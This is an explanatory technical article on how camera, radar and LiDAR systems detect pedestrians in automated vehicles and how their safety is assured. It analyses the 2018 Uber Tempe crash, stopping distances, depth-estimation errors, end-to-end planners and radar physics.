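# Safety assurance of camera-based pedestrian detection in automated driving, and the role of radar and LiDAR

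## What a pedestrian detector must do

Pedestrian detection means finding people on or near the road from a vehicle's sensor data, early enough for the vehicle to brake or steer clear of them. Most vehicles that do this rely mainly on forward-facing cameras and neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled images what a person looks like. Some also carry radar, which uses radio waves, or LiDAR, which uses laser light, and carmakers disagree about whether a car can be safe with neither. A family car with automatic emergency braking and a driverless taxi must both detect pedestrians, but to very different standards.

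In the United States, 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024, accounting for 18 percent of all traffic deaths that year. *Pedestrians* (2026), published by the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports this latest official count. Pedestrian deaths have fallen from 7,593 in 2022 but remain well above the 5,494 of 2015. The association of state road-safety offices, GHSA (2026), projects 6,732 for 2025.

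Of the pedestrian deaths in 2024, 76 percent happened in the dark and 73 percent away from intersections. Because fewer people walk at night than by day, each walk in the dark is riskier than the first figure suggests. A detector that works well only at noon on a marked crossing would not address most of these deaths. The official count also excludes people in wheelchairs and on scooters or skateboards, but a car has to stop for them too.

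### From the sensor to the brake

*From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera methods for protecting people outside cars, treats the steps from camera image to braking as one pipeline. In the detection step, the software marks a region of the image and classifies what is there, for example as a pedestrian or a cyclist. It then tracks each person by linking detections across successive images to work out speed and heading. It uses the track to predict where the person will be over the next few seconds. A planning program compares that prediction with the car's intended path and brakes if the two meet.

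Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Low sun may dazzle the camera, or a parked van may hide a child until very late. The tracker may lose someone who passes behind a tree, then treat them as a new person when they reappear. The predictor may mistake someone about to cross for someone waiting. The car may brake late because its designers required the software to reach high confidence first.

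Two of these faults occurred together in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, street-lit road, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. The car had ten cameras, eight radars and a LiDAR, and it reported no sensor fault. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contains a timeline of how the software interpreted the sensor data on her.

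The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, the LiDAR detected an unknown object. The software reclassified that object as a vehicle at 4.2 seconds, alternated several times between vehicle and unknown, and then classified it as a bicycle at 2.6 seconds. Each time the class changed, the software dropped the object's tracking history. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and predicted that each would either stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Classifying her as a pedestrian once would not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict their path only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

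The braking also failed. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's final report. It was designed to then suppress braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and it did not allow full braking if that could only reduce the severity of the crash and not prevent it. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber later changed the software so that its predictions take tracking history into account. This was a development system and is now old, but the distinction between detecting an object and recognizing a person entering the lane still holds. The car's sensors registered her in good time, but its software never consistently recognized her as a person moving into its lane. More kinds of sensor could not have fixed this, because the fault was in the software that interpreted their data.

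### Who else is watching

A miss, or false negative, occurs when the system does not detect a person who is present and relevant. How much harm it does depends on whether a human is there to make up for it.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works in the background while a human drives. It brakes by itself when a collision is imminent and the driver has done nothing, or too little. If it misses someone, an attentive driver is roughly where they would have been in a car without it. In supervised driver assistance the system steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, but a human must watch the road the whole time; SAE International, the engineering society whose scale the industry uses, calls this Level 2. In driverless operation, Level 4, the system alone is responsible. (At Level 3, in between, the human may look away but has to take over on request.)

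Suppose, for illustration, that a detector misses one in 1,000 of the people it should brake for, and that a watching driver fails to react to one in 100 of those it misses. The car then hits one in 100,000. Without the driver, it hits one in 1,000, so the detector would have to be a hundred times better to match the rate with a driver.

That calculation favours the supervised car because it assumes that the driver is watching. A human backup is useful only to the extent that someone makes sure the human is paying attention. The Uber car had an operator whose job was to take over in this situation, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. Uber had earlier stopped putting a second operator in its test cars, which the NTSB criticised for removing a layer of safety.

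Even a driverless system is responsible only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, light and weather for which its developers designed it. Uber's test cars drove themselves only on streets that the company had mapped, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and in most weather short of heavy rain and snow. The software kept self-driving to the mapped streets, but the operator had to make sure the weather was within the limits. An ODD reduces the range of conditions a detector must handle, but the developer must ensure that it handles all the conditions that remain. Uber's ODD included city streets at night, so its detector had to detect people crossing anywhere along those streets, not only at crosswalks.

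### How far away a person must be recognised

The distance a car needs in order to stop has two parts. During the delay t, between the image that first shows the person clearly enough and the moment the brakes take hold, the car goes on at its speed v and covers v·t. After that, friction between tyres and road slows it. On a level road the friction force is at most μ·m·g, where m is the car's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, a number that expresses how well the tyres grip. The car stops when that force, acting over the braking distance s, has used up its kinetic energy:

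μ·m·g·s = ½·m·v², and so s = v²/(2·μ·g)

The mass cancels. Adding the two parts gives the stopping distance:

d = v·t + v²/(2·μ·g)

At 50 km/h, which is 13.9 m/s, a delay of 0.4 s uses up 5.6 m. Braking takes another 14.0 m on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and 32.8 m on a slippery one (μ = 0.3). The car therefore needs about 20 m in the first case and 38 m in the second. Because speed enters as a square, the distances grow quickly:

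| Speed | Covered during 0.4 s | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 3 m | 8 m | 15 m |
| 50 km/h | 6 m | 20 m | 38 m |
| 72 km/h (about 45 mph) | 8 m | 37 m | 76 m |

At 50 km/h, the system must recognise a person at least 20 m away on a dry road and nearly 40 m away on a slippery one. A car that cannot determine how slippery the road is must use the larger figure or drive more slowly.

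These are minimum distances, because the formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s² (μ = 0.7), but its deceleration could increase at only 5 m/s³. Reaching the maximum therefore took 1.4 seconds, which would add about 9 m at 50 km/h. Official brake figures also leave out most of the formula's first term. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, for cars without a brake pedal, NHTSA proposed in June 2026 to measure stopping distance from the moment the electronic brake command is sent. This would exclude the time the software needs to recognise the person.

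By this measure, the car in Tempe had enough room to stop when its radar first detected the woman. She was about 110 m ahead, roughly three times the distance the car needed at its speed. By the time the software predicted an imminent collision, she was about 22 m ahead, which was less than the car's braking distance alone.

The formula also implies that the car must predict where people will walk. To avoid a collision on a dry road, a car doing 50 km/h must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach the person. At that moment, someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s is still 2 m from the point where the two would meet, and may well still be on the kerb. On a slippery road the car must brake earlier, when the person is nearly 4 m from that point. The car therefore has to start braking for some people before they are in front of it, even though most people on kerbs stay there.

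### Braking for nobody

A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection where there is no person. If it makes a car brake hard, it endangers whoever is behind. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which makes AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks, gives rear-end crashes as the reason for testing against false activation. The regulator also has 18 complaints of heavy Freightliner trucks braking with no obstacle in the road, some of them to a complete stop in the travel lane, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line. Truckers have blamed other false activations on the shadows of overpasses and on guardrails in curves.

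Even a very small error rate per image matters because a detector processes so many images. At 30 images a second, a detector that wrongly reports a person in one image out of a million does so about once in nine hours of driving. Developers can make the software wait until it detects a person in several images, but at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 m during every tenth of a second of waiting. Uber made an extreme version of this trade-off when it introduced its one-second suppression for fear of false alarms. At 45 mph, a car travels 20 m in that time.

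False alarms, such as repeated braking at shadows, also give drivers a good reason to switch AEB off, which removes its protection. NHTSA acknowledged that drivers complain about false positives, but it refused to allow a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles. AEB must also turn back on each time the driver starts the car, with one exception for off-road driving.

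Carmakers also objected to the rule's requirement that the car not touch the pedestrian dummy in any test run. They argued that this forces the system to brake earlier and on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. According to The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the head of their US association predicted that the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers. The carmakers are right that, with a given sensor and program, making the car readier to brake reduces misses but increases false alarms. Only a better detector reduces both. NHTSA had some evidence that such detectors already exist, since at least one of the six model-year 2023 cars it tested met every requirement for pedestrians. But its two tests for false activation, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two stationary vehicles, provide very little evidence of how often that car would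 brake unnecessarily in a year of ordinary traffic, and NHTSA itself called them only a baseline.

### What safety assurance means

Most cars do not yet pass such tests reliably, even on a track. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, told the regulator that 33 of the 194 model-year 2023 systems it rated by day avoided the dummy in every test condition, as did 12 of the 114 it rated at night. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the rule's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that model-year 2025 cars still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

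Passing such a test is only part of safety assurance, which means establishing, with evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety assurance has two parts, verification and validation. In verification, engineers check that the system meets its requirements, for example that the car stops short of a dummy in the dark. In validation, they check that those requirements are sufficient on real roads, where people crouch, run, carry umbrellas or push bicycles. A system can pass verification and still be unsafe. In Tempe, much of the fatal behaviour was in the design, from the discarded tracking history to the suppressed braking, so the software could have passed a test against its own specification. NHTSA runs its tests in what it describes as idealized, controlled conditions, and a pass there is evidence for verification. To claim that the car is safe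 enough for a particular city at night, the developer also needs to argue that the tests resemble the streets in the ways that matter, that the car stays within its ODD, and that the remaining misses are rare enough given whether anyone is watching the road.

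## How a camera system finds a person and judges distance

A car doing 50 km/h on a dry road must recognise a person at least 20 m ahead. If cameras are its only sensors, its software has to work out from a grid of brightness values whether someone is there and how far away they are. A system can solve one of these problems and fail at the other.

### From light to a box

Each of the millions of pixels in a camera sensor collects light for a short time, called the exposure, and turns the total into a number. A long exposure gathers more light at night but blurs anything that moves across the image. If the car turns at 20 degrees a second, an exposure of 20 milliseconds blurs the image by 0.4 degrees, nearly the width of a person 60 m away.

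The sensor can also record only a limited range of brightness, called its dynamic range. Brighter areas come out plain white, and darker areas contain only noise. Low sun and unlit roads push cameras to these limits. Many car cameras widen the range by merging a long and a short exposure, but a moving person appears in a slightly different place in each.

Some cameras record different parts of an image at slightly different times. The cameras used for *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a dataset recorded from a heavy truck on US highways, read out their pixels row by row, which typically takes 54 milliseconds. At 50 km/h a vehicle moves 0.75 m in that time. Software that ignores the delay will misplace objects slightly, especially when it compares the image with data from another sensor.

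Detection software once looked for features that engineers designed by hand, such as the pattern of edge directions along the outline of a standing person. It now uses neural networks that learn their own features. These were first convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels, and are increasingly transformers, which can also relate distant parts of the image.

Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, built a deliberately simple detector with the usual structure. The first part, called the backbone, starts out as a network for classifying ordinary pictures. It converts the camera image into a coarser grid in which each cell holds a set of numbers describing that part of the scene. Three small output networks, called heads, process this grid. One scores how likely it is that a person's centre lies in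 each cell, another estimates the person's height in pixels, and the third makes a small correction to the position. Together they produce a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The score ranks the boxes, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right 80 percent of the time. The software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. Feifel and colleagues set theirs at 0.01, which keeps almost every box and is useful for studying the full trade-off between misses and false alarms. That threshold is too low for driving, because a car that braked for every remaining box would stop almost constantly.

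This kind of detector finds only the types of object labelled in its training data, and Zhang and colleagues note that labelled images of wheelchair users and e-scooter riders are scarce. They see promise in detectors such as Grounding DINO, which search an image for whatever a written prompt describes.

Several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same person, so the list contains duplicates. To remove them, the software needs a measure of how far two boxes agree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both boxes cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

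IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Two boxes of the same size have an IoU of 0.5 if one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width.

The removal step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, here 0.5. It then repeats this with the remaining boxes. The rule cannot distinguish a duplicate from a second person, so when one adult stands almost directly behind another, it may delete the box for one of them. The car will still brake for the remaining box, but the tracker will have no history for the other person if they step out first. Some newer detectors, such as RT-DETR, learn to output each person once and skip this step.

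Researchers also use IoU to decide whether a detection is correct, usually requiring a value above 0.5. This threshold is lenient when the box is used to estimate distance. A box of the right width that covers only the upper 60 percent of a person's body has an IoU of 0.6 and counts as correct. Software that estimated distance from that box's height would place the person 67 percent too far away.

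### Inferring distance

A pixel records how bright the light is and which direction it came from, but not how far it travelled. A small object nearby and a large one far away can therefore produce the same image. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimating distance from a single image is an ill-posed problem, meaning that the image alone does not determine the answer. The software also has to use some knowledge of the world.

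One such piece of knowledge is roughly how tall people are. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give the relation between size and distance:

Z = f·H/h

The distance to a person is Z = fH/h, where H is the person's real height, h is their height in the image in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length, also in pixels. Someone twice as far away appears half as tall. In the images that Feifel and colleagues used, a 1.7 m person at 22 m is about 190 pixels tall, which implies a focal length of roughly 2,460 pixels. At 60 m, the same person is about 70 pixels tall.

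If the box is 5 pixels too short or too tall, the estimated distance is off by about 0.6 m at 22 m and about 4 m at 60 m, because the error grows with the square of the distance. A sideways error of 5 pixels shifts the person's estimated position by only 12 cm at 60 m. A camera is therefore much better suited to establishing that someone is in the lane than to establishing when the car will reach them.

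More pixels do not help if the assumed height is wrong. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *MonoLoco*, express the resulting error as

e = Z·|1 − H_assumed/H_true|

*Perceiving Humans* (2020) takes the spread of adult heights from a study of 63,000 Europeans, in which men averaged 178 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm in each group. It estimates that height variation causes an average distance error of about 1 m for a pedestrian 20 m away. The error grows in proportion to distance but is tolerable for most adult pedestrians.

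The error from assuming a typical body height is not tolerable for children. If the software takes a 1.2 m child for a 1.7 m adult, it places the child about 40 percent too far away. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 20 m to stop and starts its emergency stop when the estimated distance falls to 20 m. The child is actually 14 m away, and the car hits them at about 30 km/h. *MonStereo* (2020) confirms that methods based on typical body height fail for children and very tall people. It also notes that KITTI, a popular driving dataset, has too little variety among its pedestrians to reveal the problem, so a good average result on KITTI is weak evidence of accuracy for children.

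Other cues can correct the mistake. The point where the feet meet the road gives a distance that does not depend on body height at all. On a flat road

Z = f·Y/y

where Y is the height of the camera above the road and y is the number of pixels from the horizon down to the feet. With a camera 1.4 m above the road, the feet of a child 20 m away appear 172 pixels below the horizon. Those of an adult at 28 m would appear only 122 pixels below it, so software that checks both cues has ample grounds to reject the adult.

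Judging distance from where a person's feet meet the road requires the feet to be visible, but parked cars often hide the feet of a child about to step out between them. The method also needs the position of the horizon in the image, which shifts whenever the car pitches. If hard braking tips the camera down by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, a person 60 m away appears to be 96 m away.

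A neural network can judge distance from an object's size in the image or from where it touches the ground, and its developers do not choose which. Van Dijk and de Croon tested a depth network that was widely used at the time by pasting cars into street scenes. When they moved a car up or down the image without changing its size, the estimated distance changed roughly as it should. When they changed only the size, the estimate did not change. The network had learned to rely on the position of the ground contact, but it corrected only partly for camera pitch, which shifts that position in the image. When they pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, neither of which resembled the training data, the network treated them as flat road surface. That network is old, and newer ones may use other cues, but an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed any of this behaviour.

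Distance estimates also depend on the camera's position, so a test result from one vehicle may not apply to another. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, took a detector trained on simulated images from car height and raised the camera by 0.76 m. A standard score for correctly placed 3D boxes fell from 76 to 41 percent. The score returned to 76 percent when they replaced only the detector's depth estimates with the true values, so nearly all the loss came from errors in distance. Depth estimates based on the ground erred in the opposite direction from those the network had learned, and averaging the two cancelled much of the error. A carmaker that moves a validated detector from a saloon to a van should therefore test it again.

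A person's image also grows as the car approaches, and dividing its height by its rate of growth gives the time until the car reaches them, whatever their real size. At 50 km/h, the image of an adult 22 m away grows by about 13 pixels in a tenth of a second, but at 60 m it grows by less than 2, which is smaller than the error in the bounding box. At that distance, the software has to average over many images, which takes time.

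Two cameras side by side can measure distance without assuming the person's height, because the person appears at slightly different positions in the two images. The distance is f·B/δ, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the spacing between the cameras and δ is the difference in position in pixels. With cameras 30 cm apart, an error of one pixel at 60 m changes the estimated distance by about 5 m. Ghilotti and colleagues mounted their cameras 1.57 m apart, which would reduce this error to under 1 m, but few cars have room for that spacing behind the windscreen.

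### Networks that output depth

The last approach is to train a network to output a distance for every pixel. The network learns from images paired with true distances, which for outdoor scenes usually come from LiDAR, so even a car without LiDAR may depend on a network trained with LiDAR data. Liu and colleagues distinguish metric depth, in metres, from relative depth, which preserves the order and proportions of a scene but not its scale. A car needs metric depth, so the network must take the focal length into account, because a longer lens makes everything look closer. In a car the focal length is known, which removes one source of error that affects these networks on pictures from the internet.

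Networks that process each image separately also produce distance estimates that jump from one image to the next. If the estimate for someone standing still changes by 1 m in a tenth of a second, the person appears to be moving at 36 km/h. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces these jumps by training on clips of up to 32 images. Its smallest network processes 53 full-HD images a second, which is fast enough for driving, but this was on a data-centre chip.

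Two datasets from 2026 show how accurately cameras can now judge distance on the road. Ghilotti and colleagues trained existing networks on their highway data and measured the error in metres. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) recorded German cities with a robotaxi's sensors for *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*. They tested networks that had not been trained on those scenes and gave the error as a percentage of the distance. The table lists the best result at each range, which does not always come from the same network.

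| Recording | Cameras | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US highways, after training | One | 2.7 m (0–50 m) | 10.6 m (50–150 m) | 27.5 m (150–250 m) |
| US highways, after training | Two | 2.5 m | 8.3 m | 20.2 m |
| German cities, no training | One | 15% (0–100 m) | 33% (100–200 m) | 57% (beyond 200 m) |
| German cities, no training | Two | 13% | 17% | 18% |

Two cameras help less at short range than the geometry suggests, partly because computing power is limited. Ghilotti and colleagues had to shrink their images threefold, which lost much of the precision that a wide spacing between cameras offers. In the German recordings, the single-camera networks began to underestimate distances somewhere between 75 and 125 m. Underestimating is safer for a pedestrian than overestimating, but it can cause unnecessary braking.

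All these figures average over every measured point in the scene, and people make up very little of it. Networks built specifically for people do better. *MoSoLoco* (Borhani, Khoramdel and colleagues, 2026) estimates distance using the internal features of a detector that marks body joints, and to some extent the positions of other people in the same image. On data from a robot moving among pedestrians, its average error was 0.25 m, compared with 0.62 m for a much larger general depth network even after calibration. The 0.25 m average covers only the 92 percent of people the detector found. A robot at walking pace also works at much shorter distances than a car, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy for someone 60 m away.

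Simple geometry also remains competitive with depth networks for estimating distance. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reported distance errors of 0.5 to 0.6 m using a calibrated ground plane and 0.7 to 0.8 m using a depth network. However, its cameras were fixed above a street, so their angle to the ground never changed as a car camera's does during braking.

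These errors look manageable in town. A car at 50 km/h must recognise people 20 to 40 m ahead, and its developer can allow for an error of 2 or 3 m by making it brake that much earlier. At 72 km/h on a slippery road, the car needs 76 m, which is in the range where typical errors reach 10 m and there is less evidence. *Sparse-LiDAR Prompting of Monocular Geometry Foundations* (2026) calls reliable depth at 50 to 150 m critical for driving, yet a common benchmark stops at 80 m. Average errors also hide the most important cases, such as a child mistaken for an adult. One remedy is for the network to output its uncertainty too. The network of Bertoni and colleagues gives an interval around each distance, and a cautious planner could brake for the near end. This protects the child only if the interval widens for people unlike those the network was trained on.

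### One map from several cameras

Self-driving cars usually have cameras facing in every direction, and a person crossing in front may pass from one camera's view to the next. Current designs therefore combine the images before detecting people. A neural network extracts features from each image and uses the known position of each camera to place them in a shared grid representing the road from above, called a bird's-eye view. Output layers, called heads, then use this grid to predict 3D boxes around people.

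An occupancy map divides the space around the car into cells and estimates whether each one is occupied, whatever the object is. This helps in a case like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept switching its classification of the woman between vehicle and bicycle. A planner using an occupancy map can stop for an object whichever class it is given. The planner still has to predict where the occupied cells will move, which depends on whether they contain, for example, a person on the kerb or a litter bin.

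Even after merging the views, the network must still estimate how far along each line of sight an object is. An error of 4 m puts a person in the wrong cells. Memory also limits the range of these maps, since doubling the range at the same cell size takes four times as many cells. To fit a map 250 m across into memory, Ghilotti and colleagues had to use cells 1.25 m wide, more than twice the width of a person. In their tests, the camera-only 3D detector scored about two thirds lower at 50 to 150 m than it did below 50 m. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) also points to depth error as a cause. Its improved method gains most within 50 m, and beyond that the growing noise in depth limits what any correction can achieve.

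### When the output is a path

Unlike a system that outputs boxes or occupied cells, an end-to-end system may have no output that an engineer can identify as the pedestrian. *Argus* (2025) describes the usual form, in which a single model takes in camera images, the route, the car's own speed and sometimes radar data, and outputs a short series of waypoints and a target speed. A conventional controller turns these into steering, throttle and braking.

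There are good reasons to build cars this way. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the connections between separate modules are brittle, because one module discards information that the next one needs. Uber's software did this when it dropped the woman's tracking history. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that it has replaced specialised modules, such as those for pedestrians and traffic lights, with fewer and larger models. Waymo says the collection of modules had become impossible to maintain.

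A system that outputs only a path is harder to test than a detector that outputs boxes. An engineer can run the detector on 10,000 labelled people and count the misses. To test the path-only system, the engineer has to put a person in its way and observe whether the path stops short. Even then, the car may have stopped for a red light, or it may have carried on because it missed the person, expected them to wait, or planned badly. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such failures are hard to trace to one part of the system when developers optimise the whole system jointly. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second only because Uber's software had recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman at each step.

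Many end-to-end systems keep an internal bird's-eye or occupancy map, and developers can add a head that displays the people in it, so that engineers can measure how often the system misses someone. But the planner may not use the map correctly, so a low miss rate at the added head does not show that the car will brake. Engineers need evidence both that the system detects people and that the planner responds correctly to them.

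Open-loop tests are the easiest way to check the path a system plans, but they are weak. Researchers replay a recorded drive and measure how far the system's path departs from the human driver's. Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested seven published planners this way, along with a formula that ignores the images and continues at the current speed and direction. Over three seconds, the formula came closer to the human path than every planner that did not receive the car's speed and acceleration as a direct input, yet it would have hit something in 12 percent of the scenes. A good open-loop score is therefore almost no evidence that a system responds to pedestrians. Closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what happens next, is a better test if the simulated people look and move like real ones. *Argus* cites studies in which end-to-end systems committed violations even in scenarios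 from their own training, so success in a familiar scene offers limited reassurance.

Safety engineers have begun to adapt their methods. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) breaks the safety argument for an end-to-end vehicle into smaller claims, each with its evidence and the objections that could defeat it. Waymo runs a separate validation layer on board that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, and can block the path. Guan and colleagues recommend that developers report how often such a layer intervenes and what triggers it, since it could be so strict that the car gets stuck or too lax to add much protection.

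*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a rule-based guard that keeps the car able to stop in time, but only if perception reports the hazard correctly. This puts a pedestrian detector back in the system, inside the guard, where engineers can again count its misses. If the detector uses the same cameras as the planner, whatever hides a person from one may also hide them from the other.

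## What radar and LiDAR measure

A camera records light, and software must infer distance from the image. Radar and LiDAR send out a signal and measure how long the echo takes to return, so the distance they report does not depend on the person's height. A camera system may place a child 40 percent too far away. Radar or LiDAR would give the right distance, as long as the child returns an echo and the software does not discard it. However, pedestrians reflect radio waves weakly, and fog blocks much of a LiDAR's light.

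### Distance and speed from a radio sweep

Most car radars work at 76 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. They transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily, called a chirp. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, a guide from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explain how this gives a distance. The echo from an object at distance d returns after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the outgoing and returning signals, which produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. If the frequency rises at a rate S, the tone is

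f = S·2d/c

If a chirp sweeps 1 GHz in 40 microseconds, a person produces a tone of 8.3 MHz at 50 m and 16.7 MHz at 100 m. When several objects reflect at once, the software separates their tones with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

It can separate two tones only if they differ by at least 1/T, where T is the duration of the chirp. Since S·T is the bandwidth B, the range of frequencies that the chirp covers, the smallest difference in distance that the radar can resolve is

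Δd = c/(2B)

A 1 GHz sweep resolves 15 cm and a 4 GHz sweep just under 4 cm.

To measure speed, the radar compares successive chirps. A person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s moves only 0.056 mm in 40 microseconds, which hardly changes the tone. But it does change the phase of the echo, meaning its position within the cycle of the wave:

Δφ = 4π·v·T/λ

Here v is the approach speed and λ the wavelength. For this person the phase turns by about 10 degrees from one chirp to the next, and the radar measures this rotation, the Doppler shift, over many chirps. With a 20-millisecond burst, the radar can distinguish speeds 0.1 m/s apart. A camera system has to compare distance estimates from several images, and each estimate has its own error.

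The Doppler shift measures only motion along the line of sight. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main limits of 4D radar. If a pedestrian 20 m ahead and 2 m to the side walks straight across the road towards the car's path, their walking changes the approach speed by only 0.14 m/s, and by nothing once they are directly in front. For people crossing the road, the software therefore has to calculate sideways speed from successive positions, as it does with a camera.

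### Direction, and the person beside a parked car

Radar finds direction with a row of antennas. An echo from one side reaches the near end of the row slightly before the far end. Between two antennas a distance h apart, the phase differs by 2π·h·sin θ/λ, where θ is the direction of the object, as *MIMO-SAR* (2021) sets out. A longer row distinguishes directions more finely. Its angular resolution, in radians, is roughly

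Δθ = λ/L

where L is the length of the row, called the aperture. For a 10 cm array at 77 GHz this gives 0.039 radians, or about 2 degrees, which is 2 m across at a distance of 50 m. A camera of the kind described in the previous section has pixels about 0.02 degrees wide.

A 10 cm array with antennas half a wavelength apart would need about 51 receivers. Radars use fewer because each transmitter-receiver pair acts as one antenna position, so 6 transmitters and 9 receivers provide 54 positions.

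Resolution here means the ability to separate two objects. *Understanding Range and Angular Resolution in mmWave Radar Devices* (Quintanilla, Block and Nafisi, 2025) distinguishes it from accuracy, which is how closely the radar locates a single object. One small Texas Instruments radar can separate two objects at the same distance only if they are at least 25 degrees apart, but it locates a lone object straight ahead to within about 1 degree. A person alone on an empty road is therefore much easier for radar to locate than the 2 m figure suggests.

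If the person stands still 50 m ahead, level with the rear bumper of a parked car, the two echoes merge, because both are at the same distance to within 15 cm, fall within the same 2 m of width, and approach at the speed of the radar's own car. The merged echo resembles that of the parked car, because pedestrians reflect far less than cars do (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*). If the person stands half a metre nearer, the distances differ enough in principle to separate the echoes, but a strong echo spills into neighbouring distances and directions and can still cover a weak one. *RODNet* (2021), a neural network that detects objects in radar data at up to 25 m, missed some pedestrians who were close together, and in another scene the echo of a nearby car suppressed those of cars farther away. The problem eases as the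 car approaches, since 2 degrees is only 0.8 m across at 20 m, but by then a car doing 50 km/h must already be braking.

If the person starts walking, their echo becomes distinctive. The torso moves steadily, but each foot alternates between resting on the ground and swinging forward faster than the torso, and the arms swing too. The echo therefore spreads over a band of speeds that widens and narrows with every step, while the parked car's echo has a single speed. *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies* (Deep, Held and colleagues, 2019) simulated such patterns and compared them with measurements from a 77 GHz car radar, finding an error below 10 percent. This is good evidence that engineers can use simulated walkers to test radar software, though it does not establish how often a radar would recognise real ones. The pattern also weakens when someone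 walks across the radar's line of sight, as most people do when crossing a road, because their limbs then swing mostly sideways.

Radio waves bounce off the road and pass underneath vehicles, so radar can sometimes detect people whom a camera cannot. Scholtes and Eckstein cite work that used these indirect echoes to detect pedestrians hidden between parked cars. But indirect echoes also produce false detections, particularly near guard rails and tunnel walls, and some last long enough to be mistaken for real objects.

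### Why older radars discarded stationary objects

Everything stationary straight ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h approaches it at 50 km/h, whether it is a bridge, a manhole cover, a stopped car or a person standing in the lane. *RadarXFormer* (2026) explains that conventional radars cannot measure height because their antennas are in a horizontal row. A bridge over the road can therefore look like a vehicle stopped on the road.

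Engineers commonly dealt with this by ignoring stationary echoes, especially from objects that the radar had never recorded moving, because such echoes could trigger unnecessary braking. Scholtes and Eckstein cite an analysis of ten events in which automatic braking intervened and the driver did not. Overhead structures triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more. But ignoring stationary echoes also meant that cars could fail to brake for real obstacles. According to Volvo's manual for one 2020 model, the car's adaptive cruise control could not detect slow or stationary vehicles.

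The same rule can discard a person standing in the lane, even though the radar has received their echo. It may keep someone who walks into the lane and stops, because the radar has recorded them moving. The fact that a car has radar is therefore weak evidence that the radar helps protect pedestrians. An assessor needs to know what the software does with echoes from stationary objects.

Imaging radar adds vertically spaced antennas, so it measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. Suppose a bridge is 5 m above the road and the radar is mounted at 0.5 m. From 100 m away, the bridge is 2.6 degrees above the radar's horizontal, and an antenna array 10 cm tall can just separate it from a stopped car underneath. The software can then dismiss stationary echoes from overhead and keep the others.

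This removes the main reason for ignoring people who stand still, but the person beside the parked car remains difficult to detect. Wu and colleagues describe the echoes of imaging radars as still sparse and uneven, with limited accuracy in height. Most radars also delete echoes that do not stand out enough from their surroundings before passing the data on, and a pedestrian's weak echo is likely to be among those deleted. Some newer networks avoid this by using the data from before the deletion step.

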